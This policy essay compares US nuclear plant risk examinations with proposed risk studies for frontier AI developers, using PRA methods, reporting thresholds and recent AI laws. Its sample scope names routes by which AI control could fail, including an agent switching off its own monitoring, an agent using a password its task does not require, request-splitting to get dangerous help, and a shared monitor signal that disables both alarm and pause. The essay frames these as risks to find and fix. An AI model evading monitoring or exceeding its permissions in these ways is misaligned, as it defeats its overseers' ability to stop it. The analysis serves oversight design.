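# Adapting required nuclear plant risk studies to frontier AI developers

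## What the plant examinations were, and why they matter for AI

An Individual Plant Examination (IPE) was a plant owner's study of the risk of severe accidents at its own plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, asked every owner for one on 23 November 1988, in Generic Letter 88-20. A severe accident is one that substantially damages the reactor core, whether or not it harms anyone outside the plant. Owners looked for ways such an accident could happen, decided what to fix, and sent the results to the NRC, which reviewed them and later published comparisons across the industry. The NRC received 75 examinations covering 108 reactor units, according to its own history, *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*.

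Companies that train the most capable AI models also write about the accidents and misuse their products might cause, though largely in their own formats. Nobody seems to have proposed applying the whole nuclear programme to them, but parts of it have obvious appeal. Whether those parts would work for AI depends a good deal on why the NRC set up the programme and what it already knew at the time.

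### The Reactor Safety Study

In the 1950s and 1960s, US regulators judged reactor safety without calculating probabilities. Designers had to show that a plant could cope with each of a short list of "credible" accidents, called design-basis accidents. Regulators treated anything worse as too unlikely to matter, though nobody could say how unlikely it was. A 1957 government study estimated that a worst-case accident would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, had only a poll of experts to indicate how likely such an accident was.

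Attempts to do better went badly. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two estimates that the AEC obtained in the mid-1960s. One suggested that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. The other gave annual probabilities between 10<sup>-8</sup> and 10<sup>-16</sup>. The regulatory staff found both estimates useless. A few years later, General Electric claimed that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance were below one in 400 trillion. Experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

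In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major accident. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who recruited him, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen's method became known as probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Analysts list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, then estimate how often each would occur and what the consequences would be. Nearly 60 people worked on the study. Some of the AEC's leaders wanted it mainly to reassure the public, and one commissioner added a section comparing reactors with cars, aeroplanes and other everyday hazards.

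The final report, the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), came out in October 1975. Its most useful results surprised its sponsors. Regulators had come to think that a reactor had a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown each year. Rasmussen's team estimated the chance at one in 17,000. Wellock recounts that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several safeguards at once. The large pipe ruptures that designers had worried about contributed less.

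Critics attacked the study's numbers and its executive summary, which contained the reassuring comparisons. At the prompting of a congressional committee chairman, the NRC appointed seven outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Bartel (2016) summarizes their 1978 findings in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*. The group found the model of how wind would carry radioactivity suspect and the evacuation assumptions too optimistic. It also found that Rasmussen's team had dealt poorly with earthquakes, fires and human error, had understated its own uncertainty, and had studied only two reactors, and those only at full power. Yet the group strongly endorsed the method and praised the fault trees in particular.

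In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable. In the same statement it supported wider use of PRA, as the NRC (1997) later pointed out, but the staff seem to have heard mainly the criticism. One senior official recalled "a chilling effect" in *The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's short history of the episode.

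### Three Mile Island and the vocabulary of PRA

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped, and an unauthorized maintenance procedure kept the backup pumps from delivering water. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. Coolant drained through it while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps that the core needed. About half the fuel melted, but the NRC says the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

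Rasmussen's team correctly identified this kind of accident, a small leak made much worse by people, but the common claim that Rasmussen predicted it is a little generous. Bartel points out that the team had analysed a pressurized-water reactor from a different manufacturer, and that it had no sequence in which operators shut down pumps they needed because they misread a meter. A PRA can apparently get its headline number wrong and miss the exact chain of events, and still help engineers look in the right place.

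The accident also helps explain the vocabulary. The NRC starts from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what happens if it does. To answer the first, an analyst picks a starting event, such as the loss of the main pumps, and draws an event tree. Each fork represents the success or failure of a system or action that the plant needs at that moment. At Three Mile Island, the backup pumps did not deliver water, the relief valve did not close again, and the operators did not keep the emergency pumps running. One path through the forks is called an accident sequence. Many sequences end in a safe shutdown, but some end in core damage.

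An event tree doesn't show why the backup pumps might fail. To work that out, the analyst draws a second diagram, a fault tree, which starts with the failure and works backwards through the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. A pump may fail to start, lose power, or be blocked by a closed valve. If either of two pumps is enough, the backup fails only when both do. But if the same crew maintains both pumps in the same wrong way, that one mistake can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one cause that disables several safeguards the analyst had counted as separate. Overlooking such failures had made earlier estimates unreliable.

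The fault trees supply a probability for each fork, given what has already failed. Analysts can then estimate a frequency for each sequence and, as the NRC explains, add up the frequencies of those that end in core damage. The total is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the reactor's fuel.

A PRA can stop there or go on. A footnote in the text of Generic Letter 88-20, the NRC's *Individual Plant Examination for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1988), gives the standard division:

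| Level | What the analyst estimates |
| --- | --- |
| I | How often the core suffers damage, from failures of equipment and people |
| II | How the containment building holds up, and how much radioactive material escapes |
| III | Where the material travels, and what it does to people's health |

A PRA improves on the older analyses mostly by covering more accidents. It considers thousands of sequences, including those with several failures at once, whereas the older analyses looked at a handful of design-basis accidents. A few sequences usually account for most of the total risk, so engineers know where to focus their effort. Both points come from *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*, a 2000 letter in which the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards defended PRA against its critics. The committee conceded that completeness "remains an issue", because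 an analyst can always have left out a sequence, but it thought a major omission unlikely by then because so many different teams had done PRAs.

### Cheap repairs at plants already judged safe

After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission called for continuing studies of the probabilities and consequences of accidents, including meltdowns. The NRC meanwhile ordered changes that amounted to more than 6,400 action items across the industry, or about 90 per plant. In October 1980 it also gave notice that it might write a general rule on how well plants must be able to withstand a severe accident. The industry responded with its own research programme, and by 1984 had concluded that such accidents were extremely improbable and would do less harm than earlier studies had calculated.

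The NRC dropped the idea of a rule the following year. In its *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants* (1985), the Commission concluded that existing plants "pose no undue risk to public health and safety" and saw no present basis for new requirements. It still planned to have every plant examined.

Those two positions are more consistent than they seem. By 1985 the government had sponsored 11 PRAs of particular plants, and the industry many more. Each had exposed weaknesses more or less peculiar to that plant, and a change of procedure or a minor modification had generally been enough to deal with them. The Commission reasoned that the plants nobody had yet studied probably had such weaknesses too, and that only a systematic search would find them. It said explicitly that it did not need the search to decide whether a plant was adequately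 safe or complied with the rules. Environmental groups that saw a draft had complained that the Commission relied too heavily on PRA, but that criticism does not apply to its judgment that plants could keep running, which it made before the examinations.

The letter of November 1988 put the plan into effect. In it the NRC gave each owner four purposes:

1. to learn how severe accidents unfold;
2. to find out which accident sequences were likeliest at its own plant;
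3. to form a "more quantitative" idea of how probable core damage and a release of radioactivity were, all sequences taken together;
4. if necessary, to reduce those probabilities by changing equipment and procedures.

Only the third purpose concerns overall numbers, and the NRC did not ask owners to beat a particular figure. It also wanted owners to involve their own engineers in the work, so that what the engineers learned would inform training and procedures.

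The 1988 request covered accidents that begin inside the plant, such as equipment failures and internal flooding. On 28 June 1991, the NRC added external causes in a supplement, *Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1991). It covered earthquakes, high winds, external floods, and nearby transport and industrial accidents, as well as fires inside the plant, which the first round had left out. The supplement kept the four purposes nearly unchanged but replaced "more quantitative" with "qualitative". The staff stressed that the key outcome was knowledge and improvements, and for some hazards they accepted simple screening in place of a PRA. For AI, the most encouraging part of the programme may be that the NRC was willing to require a risk study without insisting on a bottom-line number.

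The agency received 70 of these external-event studies. It published its comparison of the first round, NUREG-1560, in December 1997, and its comparison of the second, NUREG-1742, in April 2002. The programme took more than 13 years from first letter to last report.

### Frontier AI developers and their risk documents

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators define the category by computing power and revenue. Discussion of catastrophic risks from these models focuses mainly on misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a model helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a damaging cyberattack. In loss of control, a model pursues goals that its developer and users did not intend, and people cannot correct or stop it.

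Developers already publish a lot about these risks. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which abilities it regards as dangerous, how it will test for them, and what safeguards it will add when a model has them. A system card accompanies a new model and gives the test results. In a risk report, a company argues how much danger its models currently pose with their safeguards in place. Of the three, the risk report is closest to a plant examination. Here, an AI examination means a risk study that the law would require of each frontier AI developer, with a public summary.

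The best argument for borrowing from nuclear practice is that other people can check an assumption once it is written down. WASH-1400 is a good example. Rasmussen's team had spelled out its reasoning, so the Lewis group could object specifically to the wind model, the evacuation scheme and the thin treatment of fire. The repairs followed the criticisms quite closely. Bartel lists new research on earthquakes at one national laboratory, and on fires and human error at another.

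OpenAI has defined one of its thresholds, which is typical of those in AI safety frameworks, as the point at which a model gives a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Two careful people could test the same model, disagree about whether it had reached that point, and be unable to find the assumption they disagreed on. The threshold also covers only what a model can do. A PRA would require the company to write down estimates, however rough, of how many people would try to create such a threat, how often they would succeed and how many others they would hurt.

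One objection is that a general-purpose AI model is not bounded the way a nuclear plant is. A plant has a site, a set of drawings, a licensed crew and a list of pumps. Customers can use a model wherever they like, for tasks its developer may never have imagined, and its successor may arrive within months. An analyst would hardly know where to begin drawing event trees for all of that.

A second difference, less obvious and perhaps more troublesome, is that AI has no agreed equivalent of core damage. Every serious reactor accident has to pass through core damage, as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards observed, so a Level I study is useful even if nobody goes on to estimate casualties. Theft of a model might be a comparable event for AI, and a model evading its developer's monitoring might be another, but a customer can extract dangerous instructions through an ordinary account without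 either happening. The hazards in the 1991 supplement also did not include deliberate attacks. Unlike an earthquake, someone who wants to misuse a model will look for a path that the safeguards miss, and will keep trying.

An examination is still possible, though all this probably narrows what it could cover. Some parts of a developer resemble a plant: the computers that hold its models, the staff who can reach them, the filters that block dangerous requests, and the monitoring of its own AI agents. These have owners and written procedures, and they can fail in combinations that an outsider could list. Examining only these parts would reveal little about AI's effects on the world at large, but it might still find the kind of local, cheaply fixed weakness that the NRC was looking for.

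The NRC's starting point is harder to reproduce. By 1988 it was settled that plants could run, and an owner could report a weakness without reopening that question, unless the plant turned out to break existing rules. The equivalent question for frontier AI is not settled. A company asked to examine its own models would expect the public, and perhaps a court, to read the result as evidence on whether it should have released them at all, and would presumably write with those readers in mind.

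The programme had six parts: a common scope for all owners, a way of calculating risk, review and repair, comparison across plants, access for outsiders, and checks against real events. Some relied on what the nuclear industry had built up over decades, such as records of how often a valve sticks or groups of plants with similar designs, and AI developers have little of either. Others may have needed only a regulator willing to ask. To judge whether each part could work for AI, we need to know what it relied on at the plants and whether AI developers and their regulators have that or a substitute.

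## The order to examine and its common scope

Every owner had to look for the same kinds of accident, report them by the same criteria and submit the same items, so the NRC received 75 answers to the same questions.

### A request that owners had to answer

In its letter of November 1988, the NRC told owners, "You are requested to perform an Individual Plant Examination," and it expected the results within three years. An owner that ignored the letter would have broken a term of its licence, because the NRC made the request under section 50.54(f) of its regulations, which is a condition of every reactor's operating licence. Under that section, when the Commission asks, an owner must submit written statements, signed under oath or affirmation, that help the Commission decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence.

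This let the NRC require information, but it couldn't use the same section to make an owner replace a pump. To require a replacement, it needed either a breach of existing rules or a separate analysis showing that the change was worth its cost. The NRC also had to justify its request for information, and it put the justification in its public document room. The staff estimated that each response would take 8,100 person-hours, or about four people working full-time for a year.

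The staff then spent nine months on the instructions. They issued draft guidance in January 1989, held a workshop a few weeks later, and published the final version that August with every comment and their replies. The covering letter, the NRC's *Initiation of The Individual Plant Examination For Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1989), gave owners 60 days to propose a method and a schedule. The industry had therefore read and debated the instructions before any owner had to commit to a plan.

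Owners could choose among three methods:

1. a PRA of at least Level I, using current methods, plus an analysis of how the containment building would perform;
2. a method from the industry's own research programme, with corrections specified by the NRC's staff, for the part of the accident up to core damage;
3. any other systematic method that the staff accepted.

An owner that already had a PRA could submit it early after certifying that it matched the plant at that time. So the NRC set the questions and left much of the calculation to the owners.

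The NRC staff saw "little controversy regarding methods" for analyzing the first half of an accident, in which the core comes to melt. They were much less sure about the second half, when molten fuel leaves the reactor vessel and attacks the containment, and experts disagreed widely about several of the processes involved. The NRC kept the second half in the study anyway and asked owners to consider the range of possible outcomes. It held back only on expensive repairs, and did not expect major changes to containments until its own research had caught up. Most questions about frontier AI look more like the second half, so the NRC's approach is a useful precedent.

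The NRC also divided the work into stages. It put off external hazards so its staff could decide which ones needed a systematic search and develop simpler methods. In the meantime, it told owners to keep any relevant notes from walking through the plant. In the second round, in 1991, the NRC gave owners a list of five hazards and told them to confirm that it omitted no hazards specific to their site. A plant near an active volcano, for example, had to consider eruptions.

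Every owner had to examine how reliably their plant could remove the heat that fuel keeps giving off after a reactor shuts down. This was an open question for the NRC, which had already concluded that a single fix for all plants would not be worth the money. It therefore made the question part of the examinations and shared what it had learned from six earlier case studies. Owners could also benefit, because if an examination dealt with one of the NRC's unresolved safety issues, the NRC would close that issue for that plant once it had accepted the results.

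Finally, each owner had to arrange an independent in-house review and describe it in the submission. The reviewers could work for the same company as long as they had not produced the study.

### What owners reported and what they kept

The NRC did not want every sequence that a PRA can generate. It asked for "functional sequences", which group failures by the job that the plant failed to do, such as cooling the core, whichever pump or valve was at fault. An owner had to report a functional sequence that met any of these criteria:

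1. It contributed at least 10<sup>-6</sup> per reactor-year, or one in a million, to core damage.
2. It contributed at least 5 per cent of the plant's total core damage frequency.
3. Its frequency was at least 10<sup>-6</sup>, and it led to containment failure and a release at least as large as a benchmark taken from WASH-1400.
4. It contributed to accidents that bypass the containment, where these had a frequency above 10<sup>-7</sup>.
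5. The owner thought it important, on the basis of earlier studies or engineering judgment.

Together, the first two criteria required a plant's owner to report every sequence with a frequency at or above the smaller of 10<sup>-6</sup> and 0.05T, where T is the plant's total core damage frequency. The two thresholds are equal when T is 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. At a plant with a total of 10<sup>-4</sup>, the owner had to report everything down to 10<sup>-6</sup>, or 1 per cent of the total. At a plant with a total of 10<sup>-5</sup>, the threshold fell to 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup>, so a low total did not exempt an owner from reporting. The third criterion looks redundant, because the first already covers every sequence frequent enough to meet it. Perhaps the staff wanted owners to identify the sequences with large releases.

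The staff said these numerical criteria were not "a threshold for vulnerability". The staff also did not define a vulnerability, and left each owner to make an initial judgment about which weaknesses deserved repair.

The NRC listed the minimum contents of a submission in an appendix. Owners had to supply the event trees, the data behind them and its sources, and the fault trees for the systems that contributed most. For each reported sequence, they had to explain how the accident would unfold, what they had assumed, and how they expected operators to respond. They also had to list the improvements they had chosen, with a schedule and any drawbacks. The estimated core damage frequency was only one of the 11 items, and owners had to include its assumptions, the basis for them, and the sources of uncertainty.

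Owners kept all the other documents. This second tier included the remaining trees, inspection notes, and anything else an auditor would need to check the study. Owners had to keep these documents for as long as they held the licence, unless newer ones replaced them. If the study relied on an operator action, such as opening a stuck valve by hand, the owner also had to have a written procedure giving assurance that operators could and would do it.

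### What the law asks of AI developers

California became the first state to put comparable duties on frontier AI developers when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its main requirements, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), are that developers publish a safety framework, post a report before they release a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report serious incidents. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025).

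New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York and California both cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. Both put the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold that New York copied from California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

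The European Union instead published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Signatories agree to examine four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They build scenarios for each and estimate probability and severity, in numbers or in words. The Act's duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

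| | What the developer or owner assesses | By when | In what form | For whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plant examinations | Accident sequences, reported by fixed criteria | Within three years | One submission with set contents | The NRC |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, under the developer's own framework | Before releasing a new model | Framework, model report and risk assessments | The public and the Office of Emergency Services |
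| RAISE Act | The same | By release, and every three months for internal use | Framework, model report and summaries | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code | Four listed risks, and others the developer identifies | By release | Framework and model report | The EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |

All three AI regimes require more documentation, more often, than the NRC did, but in the two states developers decide most of what goes into it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe how it handles ten topics, including how it defines dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company. Every large developer must cover the same topics but chooses its own thresholds, scenarios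 and methods, so one company can set a looser threshold than another and both comply.

The quarterly duty has a similar gap. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Its framework has to cover the subject, so it must make some assessment, but nobody tells it which accidents to assess.

New York's legislators seem to have wanted more than this. They found that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" were necessary because developers' voluntary reports were not consistent enough, but the law they wrote standardizes only the headings. It does let the new office make rules and consider additional reporting requirements if these would help safety and transparency. The office could perhaps ask for a common scope without new legislation, though nobody can test how far this power goes until the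 law takes effect. State Senator Gounardes's bill, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would require the office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028.

The EU Code comes closest to the NRC's approach because it names risks that every signatory must examine. But a risk such as "loss of control" is much broader than an accident sequence, so two signatories could examine it without considering any of the same events.

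On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law and the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors will check whether a developer complies with its obligations, which is easier than checking whether it has considered the right accidents.

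Congress could still override the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that two members of the House, a Republican and a Democrat, circulated in June 2026. It would have pre-empted state laws for three years. On 23 July the Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Its sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congress had passed neither by early December. A national law might be the better place to set a common scope, because the NRC's programme also depended on one regulator asking everyone the same thing.

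### A stricter option from other industries

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, examined the use of risk models in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They define a risk model as a set of scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm, with estimates of how likely and how severe each one is. They found that mature industries often make such models compulsory and tie them to international standards. For AI, they sketch one possible arrangement in which regulators would require developers to model their risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with tolerances set in advance before certifying a system for use.

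The first step of the arrangement in the survey closely resembles a plant examination, but the rest goes well beyond one. The NRC accepted in-house reviewers, set no numerical limit for owners to meet, and was dealing with plants that were already running. Under the survey's arrangement, a high risk estimate could keep a product off the market. That would give the study force, but also give the developer a strong reason to produce a low estimate. Touzet and colleagues leave the level of tolerance to policymakers and present the arrangement as one coherent option among others.

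They also found that every industry combined probabilities with firm guarantees against particular unacceptable events. Nuclear plants had design-basis rules long before anyone calculated a core damage frequency, and the examinations were added to those rules. AI developers can't yet give many such guarantees, because training produces a model whose inner workings nobody designed and few people can interpret. A risk tolerance for AI would therefore have to provide some of the protection that other rules provided at the plants.

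For now, there seems to be a good case for having developers model accidents on a common plan, and auditors check the work, before anyone tries to agree on how much risk is too much.

### What would count as an accident

Even the first step requires defining a bad outcome. Nuclear plant analysts used core damage, but AI has several candidates and no agreement on any of them.

The state laws define catastrophic risk. In New York, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. This definition is reasonably precise, but it measures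 harm too late in the chain of events to be much use in examining a company. Whether 50 people die after a theft depends on the thieves, the police, the hospitals and luck. A casualty count belongs to Level III of a PRA, and a study that counted only casualties would have left out the accident at Three Mile Island.

The capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks have the opposite problem, because they come too early in the path from capability to harm. Touzet and colleagues write that capabilities are "sources of risks, not risks themselves". A very capable model that is well secured can pose less risk than a weaker one that leaks.

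The NRC's 1988 letter to plant owners didn't define "core damage" either, though it used the phrase throughout. An analyst could count a core as damaged once water fell below the top of the fuel, or only once the metal cladding around the fuel passed a set temperature. Two owners could therefore classify the same borderline accident differently. If the nuclear programme could tolerate that, perhaps an AI programme could tolerate some vagueness too.

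I find this reply weaker than it looks.

The possible definitions of core damage are stages in one physical sequence, in which the water level falls, the fuel heats up, the cladding fails and the fuel melts. A melted core meets every definition, so plant owners could disagree only about borderline cases. The events that could serve as the AI equivalent of core damage don't form a sequence, because any of them can happen without the others.

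The NRC's reporting criteria covered core damage, accidents that break the containment, and accidents that bypass it. The threshold for bypass was one-tenth of the threshold for core damage. Plant owners could search for all three without adding them together. An AI regulator could likewise choose a few end states, meaning the outcomes at which an accident sequence stops, and ask for a separate account of each.

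Because the end states are kept separate, there is no single total. If theft becomes less likely over a year and evasion of monitoring more likely, the company can't say whether it has become safer unless it decides how many thefts are as bad as one evasion. A regulator that wanted to apply tolerances would need one for each end state.

Any set of end states will also be incomplete, because an AI catastrophe might happen without involving any of them. That seems tolerable in a programme that looks for weaknesses to repair, but it would be a serious defect in one that certifies products as safe.

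### A sample scope

Nobody seems to have drafted a common scope of this kind for AI, but the NRC's letters suggest what one might contain. It would cover the parts of a developer that most resemble a plant, namely its computers, staff, filters and monitoring. Three end states would be enough to begin with:

- **Theft.** An unauthorized person obtains a working copy of a model.
- **Unstopped agent.** An AI agent inside the company completes a forbidden action, such as switching off its own monitoring, before anyone stops it.
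- **Dangerous help.** A customer obtains a complete answer to a request on the regulator's confidential list, and still has an account a day later.

Each of these either happens or doesn't, and two people looking at the same records should usually agree on which. The regulator would then give every developer the same starting events:

| Starting event | End state to examine |
| --- | --- |
| An outsider obtains an engineer's login | Theft |
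| An employee with legitimate access tries to copy a model | Theft |
| A supplier's software update contains hostile code | Theft, unstopped agent |
| The monitoring system stops recording while agents keep working | Unstopped agent |
| An agent finds a password that its task does not require | Unstopped agent, theft |
| A customer splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces | Dangerous help |

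Developers would have to add anything specific to their own operations to the common scope, as a nuclear plant near a volcano did. For example, a company that lets a business partner store its models would also need to examine the partner's security.

Take the failure of the monitoring system. Suppose it happens four times a year, and that during one failure in 50 an agent attempts a forbidden action. Three safeguards remain. An alarm should alert a member of staff, an automatic control should pause the agents, and limits on the agent's permissions should block the action. If these fail one time in 10, one time in 20 and one time in 10, and do so independently, the frequency of the end state is

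4 × 1/50 × 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 0.00004 per year.

But suppose the alarm and the automatic pause both depend on the same signal from the monitoring system, so that whenever the alarm fails, the pause fails too. The factor of 1/20 no longer applies, and the frequency rises 20-fold, to 0.0008 per year. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. Even so, an engineer required to draw the tree would have to ask what triggers the pause, and might then discover the shared signal. Giving the pause its own signal could be a cheap repair.

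A developer would report a sequence if it met any of four conditions:

1. It makes up at least 5 per cent of the estimated frequency of its end state.
2. After the starting event, one person or one failed component is enough to complete it.
3. A test team of a standard size, with a standard amount of time and access, succeeds in carrying it out.
4. The developer considers it important for some other reason.

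The conditions include no absolute threshold like one in a million, because nobody has the data to choose one sensibly. The 5 per cent rule needs less data because it uses only each route's share of the total. If a developer underestimates the likelihood of every route to theft by a factor of ten, the shares stay the same, and it must report the same routes. Uneven errors would change which routes it reports, so the second and third conditions don't depend on estimates. A developer might also split one route into several, each just under 5 per cent. The regulator could prevent most of this by grouping sequences according to which safeguards fail, much as the NRC grouped them by function.

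The third condition is based on how the NRC handled earthquakes in 1991. At most sites, an owner could skip calculating how often earthquakes would damage the core. Instead, the staff assigned the site a "review level earthquake", and the owner reported the plant's capacity to withstand shaking if that capacity was below the assigned level. The staff stressed that the level was a threshold for reporting, not a test of whether a plant was adequate. A standard test team could serve the same purpose for AI, but surviving its test would be weaker evidence than surviving the earthquake analysis, because real attackers adapt and some will have more time than the testers.

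Developers would publish the results for each starting event, an outline of the reported sequences, the main assumptions, and the planned repairs with their dates. They would keep the full trees, test records and network layouts for auditors. Some material, such as a working method of stealing a model, would have to go to the regulator in confidence, and New York is already required to set up a confidential channel for summaries of internal risk. The retention period would need some thought, because developers who redact a published document under the New York State Senate's Act must keep the full version for five years, whereas plant owners kept their files for as long as they held a licence.

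The NRC's rule about operators would apply to AI developers almost unchanged. A developer that counted on switching off a misbehaving model within an hour would need a written procedure and some assurance that its staff could and would follow it. The NRC also suggested that plant owners decide in advance who could order the venting of a containment, and make sure everyone involved knew who that was. A developer could do the same for shutting down a model.

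## Calculating risk with and without failure data

The frequency worked out above for an unstopped agent came from invented figures. Plant owners did the same kind of multiplication, but they could look up many of their inputs. Written as a formula, a plant's core damage frequency, F, is a sum over the sequences that end in core damage:

F = f<sub>1</sub>P<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub> + f<sub>3</sub>P<sub>3</sub> + …

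Here f<sub>1</sub> is how often sequence 1 starts, and P<sub>1</sub> is the product of the failure probabilities along it. Each probability must account for what has already gone wrong. An analyst who forgets this can make a plant look several times safer than it is.

### A station blackout

In a station blackout, a plant loses power from the grid and from its own backup generators. Most of its pumps stop, but the fuel keeps producing heat. Batteries run the instruments and some controls for a few hours, but then the operators need the power back.

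The figures here are illustrative. Suppose a plant loses the grid 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, either of which can run the essential pumps, and each fails 3 per cent of the time. When both fail, the staff do not restore power in time in 20 per cent of cases. If the generators fail independently, the frequency of core damage from this sequence is

0.05 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.000009 per year,

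or 9 in a million. One such plant would have to run for about 110,000 years, on average, to have this accident once, so nobody could measure the figure by waiting. But grid failures and generator tests happen often enough to count, and the analyst can calculate from them how often the rare combination should occur.

Generators can also suffer common-cause failures, though, such as a bad batch of fuel that stops both. Suppose that 5 per cent of generator failures also disable the other generator. A simple way to allow for this is to add a second term:

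0.05 × (0.05 × 0.03) × 0.2 = 0.000015 per year.

The total is now 24 in a million, and the shared causes account for more than half of it. (The simple method counts the shared failures twice. Taking them out of the first term gives 23 in a million, which hardly matters when the 5 per cent is itself uncertain.)

The shared causes also affect which upgrade is worth buying. Suppose the owner is considering adding a third generator that also fails 3 per cent of the time. If it is the same model as the other two, a shared cause would disable all three. The owner could instead choose a different design with its own fuel supply.

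| | Core damage per million years, ignoring shared causes | Including shared causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two generators | 9 | 24 |
| Third generator of the same model | 0.3 | 15 |
| Third generator of a different design | 0.3 | 0.7 |

An analyst who ignored shared causes would see no difference between the two purchases, and the owner would presumably take the cheaper one.

### Where the plants got their numbers

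Analysts could start with industry records to estimate how often the grid failed and how reliable the generators were. Many plants used similar pumps, valves and diesels, and operators tested the emergency equipment on a schedule, so there was enough data to estimate a failure rate for each common component. The 20 per cent in the example would come from comparing how long past power cuts had lasted with how long the batteries could last.

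An owner also had its own plant's history, which was more relevant but much shorter. Analysts combined the two by Bayesian updating, a rule for revising an estimate as evidence comes in. Suppose the industry record deserves as much weight as 100 starts with 3 failures, and the owner's generators have failed 5 times in 60 starts. The updated estimate is

(3 + 5) / (100 + 60) = 0.05.

The result falls between the plant's own rate of 8.3 per cent and the industry's rate of 3 per cent. If the owner ran more tests, it would rely less on the industry figure. The initial weight given to that figure should depend on how similar the plants are.

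Common-cause failures were harder to estimate, because a single plant might never have had one. Analysts had to read failure reports from many plants and judge which causes could have spread to a second machine.

Estimating human error took even more judgment. A widely used method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, splits a job into small actions, assigns each a basic error probability, and adjusts it for things like stress and confusing labels. It also has formulas for people who influence each other. Suppose a worker has a 3 in 1,000 chance of leaving a valve closed, and a colleague who checks the work has the same chance of missing the error. If they acted independently, both would fail about 9 times in a million. If the checker depends heavily on the first worker, the method raises the checker's chance of missing the error to (1 + 0.003)/2, or about a half. The probability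 that both fail is then 1.5 in 1,000, about 167 times higher, because of an analyst's opinion about how closely the two people work together.

So the plant studies contained a lot of expert judgment, and their totals were less certain than they looked. But they also used measured quantities, and anyone who doubted the generator figure could check the test log.

### What clean tests can support

Nobody has a record of frontier AI models causing catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so a developer might hope to use its safety tests instead. Suppose it runs n tests and the model passes every one. If the model's true chance of failing is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest p that the record leaves plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level, is the one for which

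(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

When n is large, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. Three hundred tests without a failure therefore support only the claim that the model fails less than about 1 per cent of the time. At a 1 per cent failure rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one failure. To support a rate of one in a million, the developer would need three million such tests without a failure.

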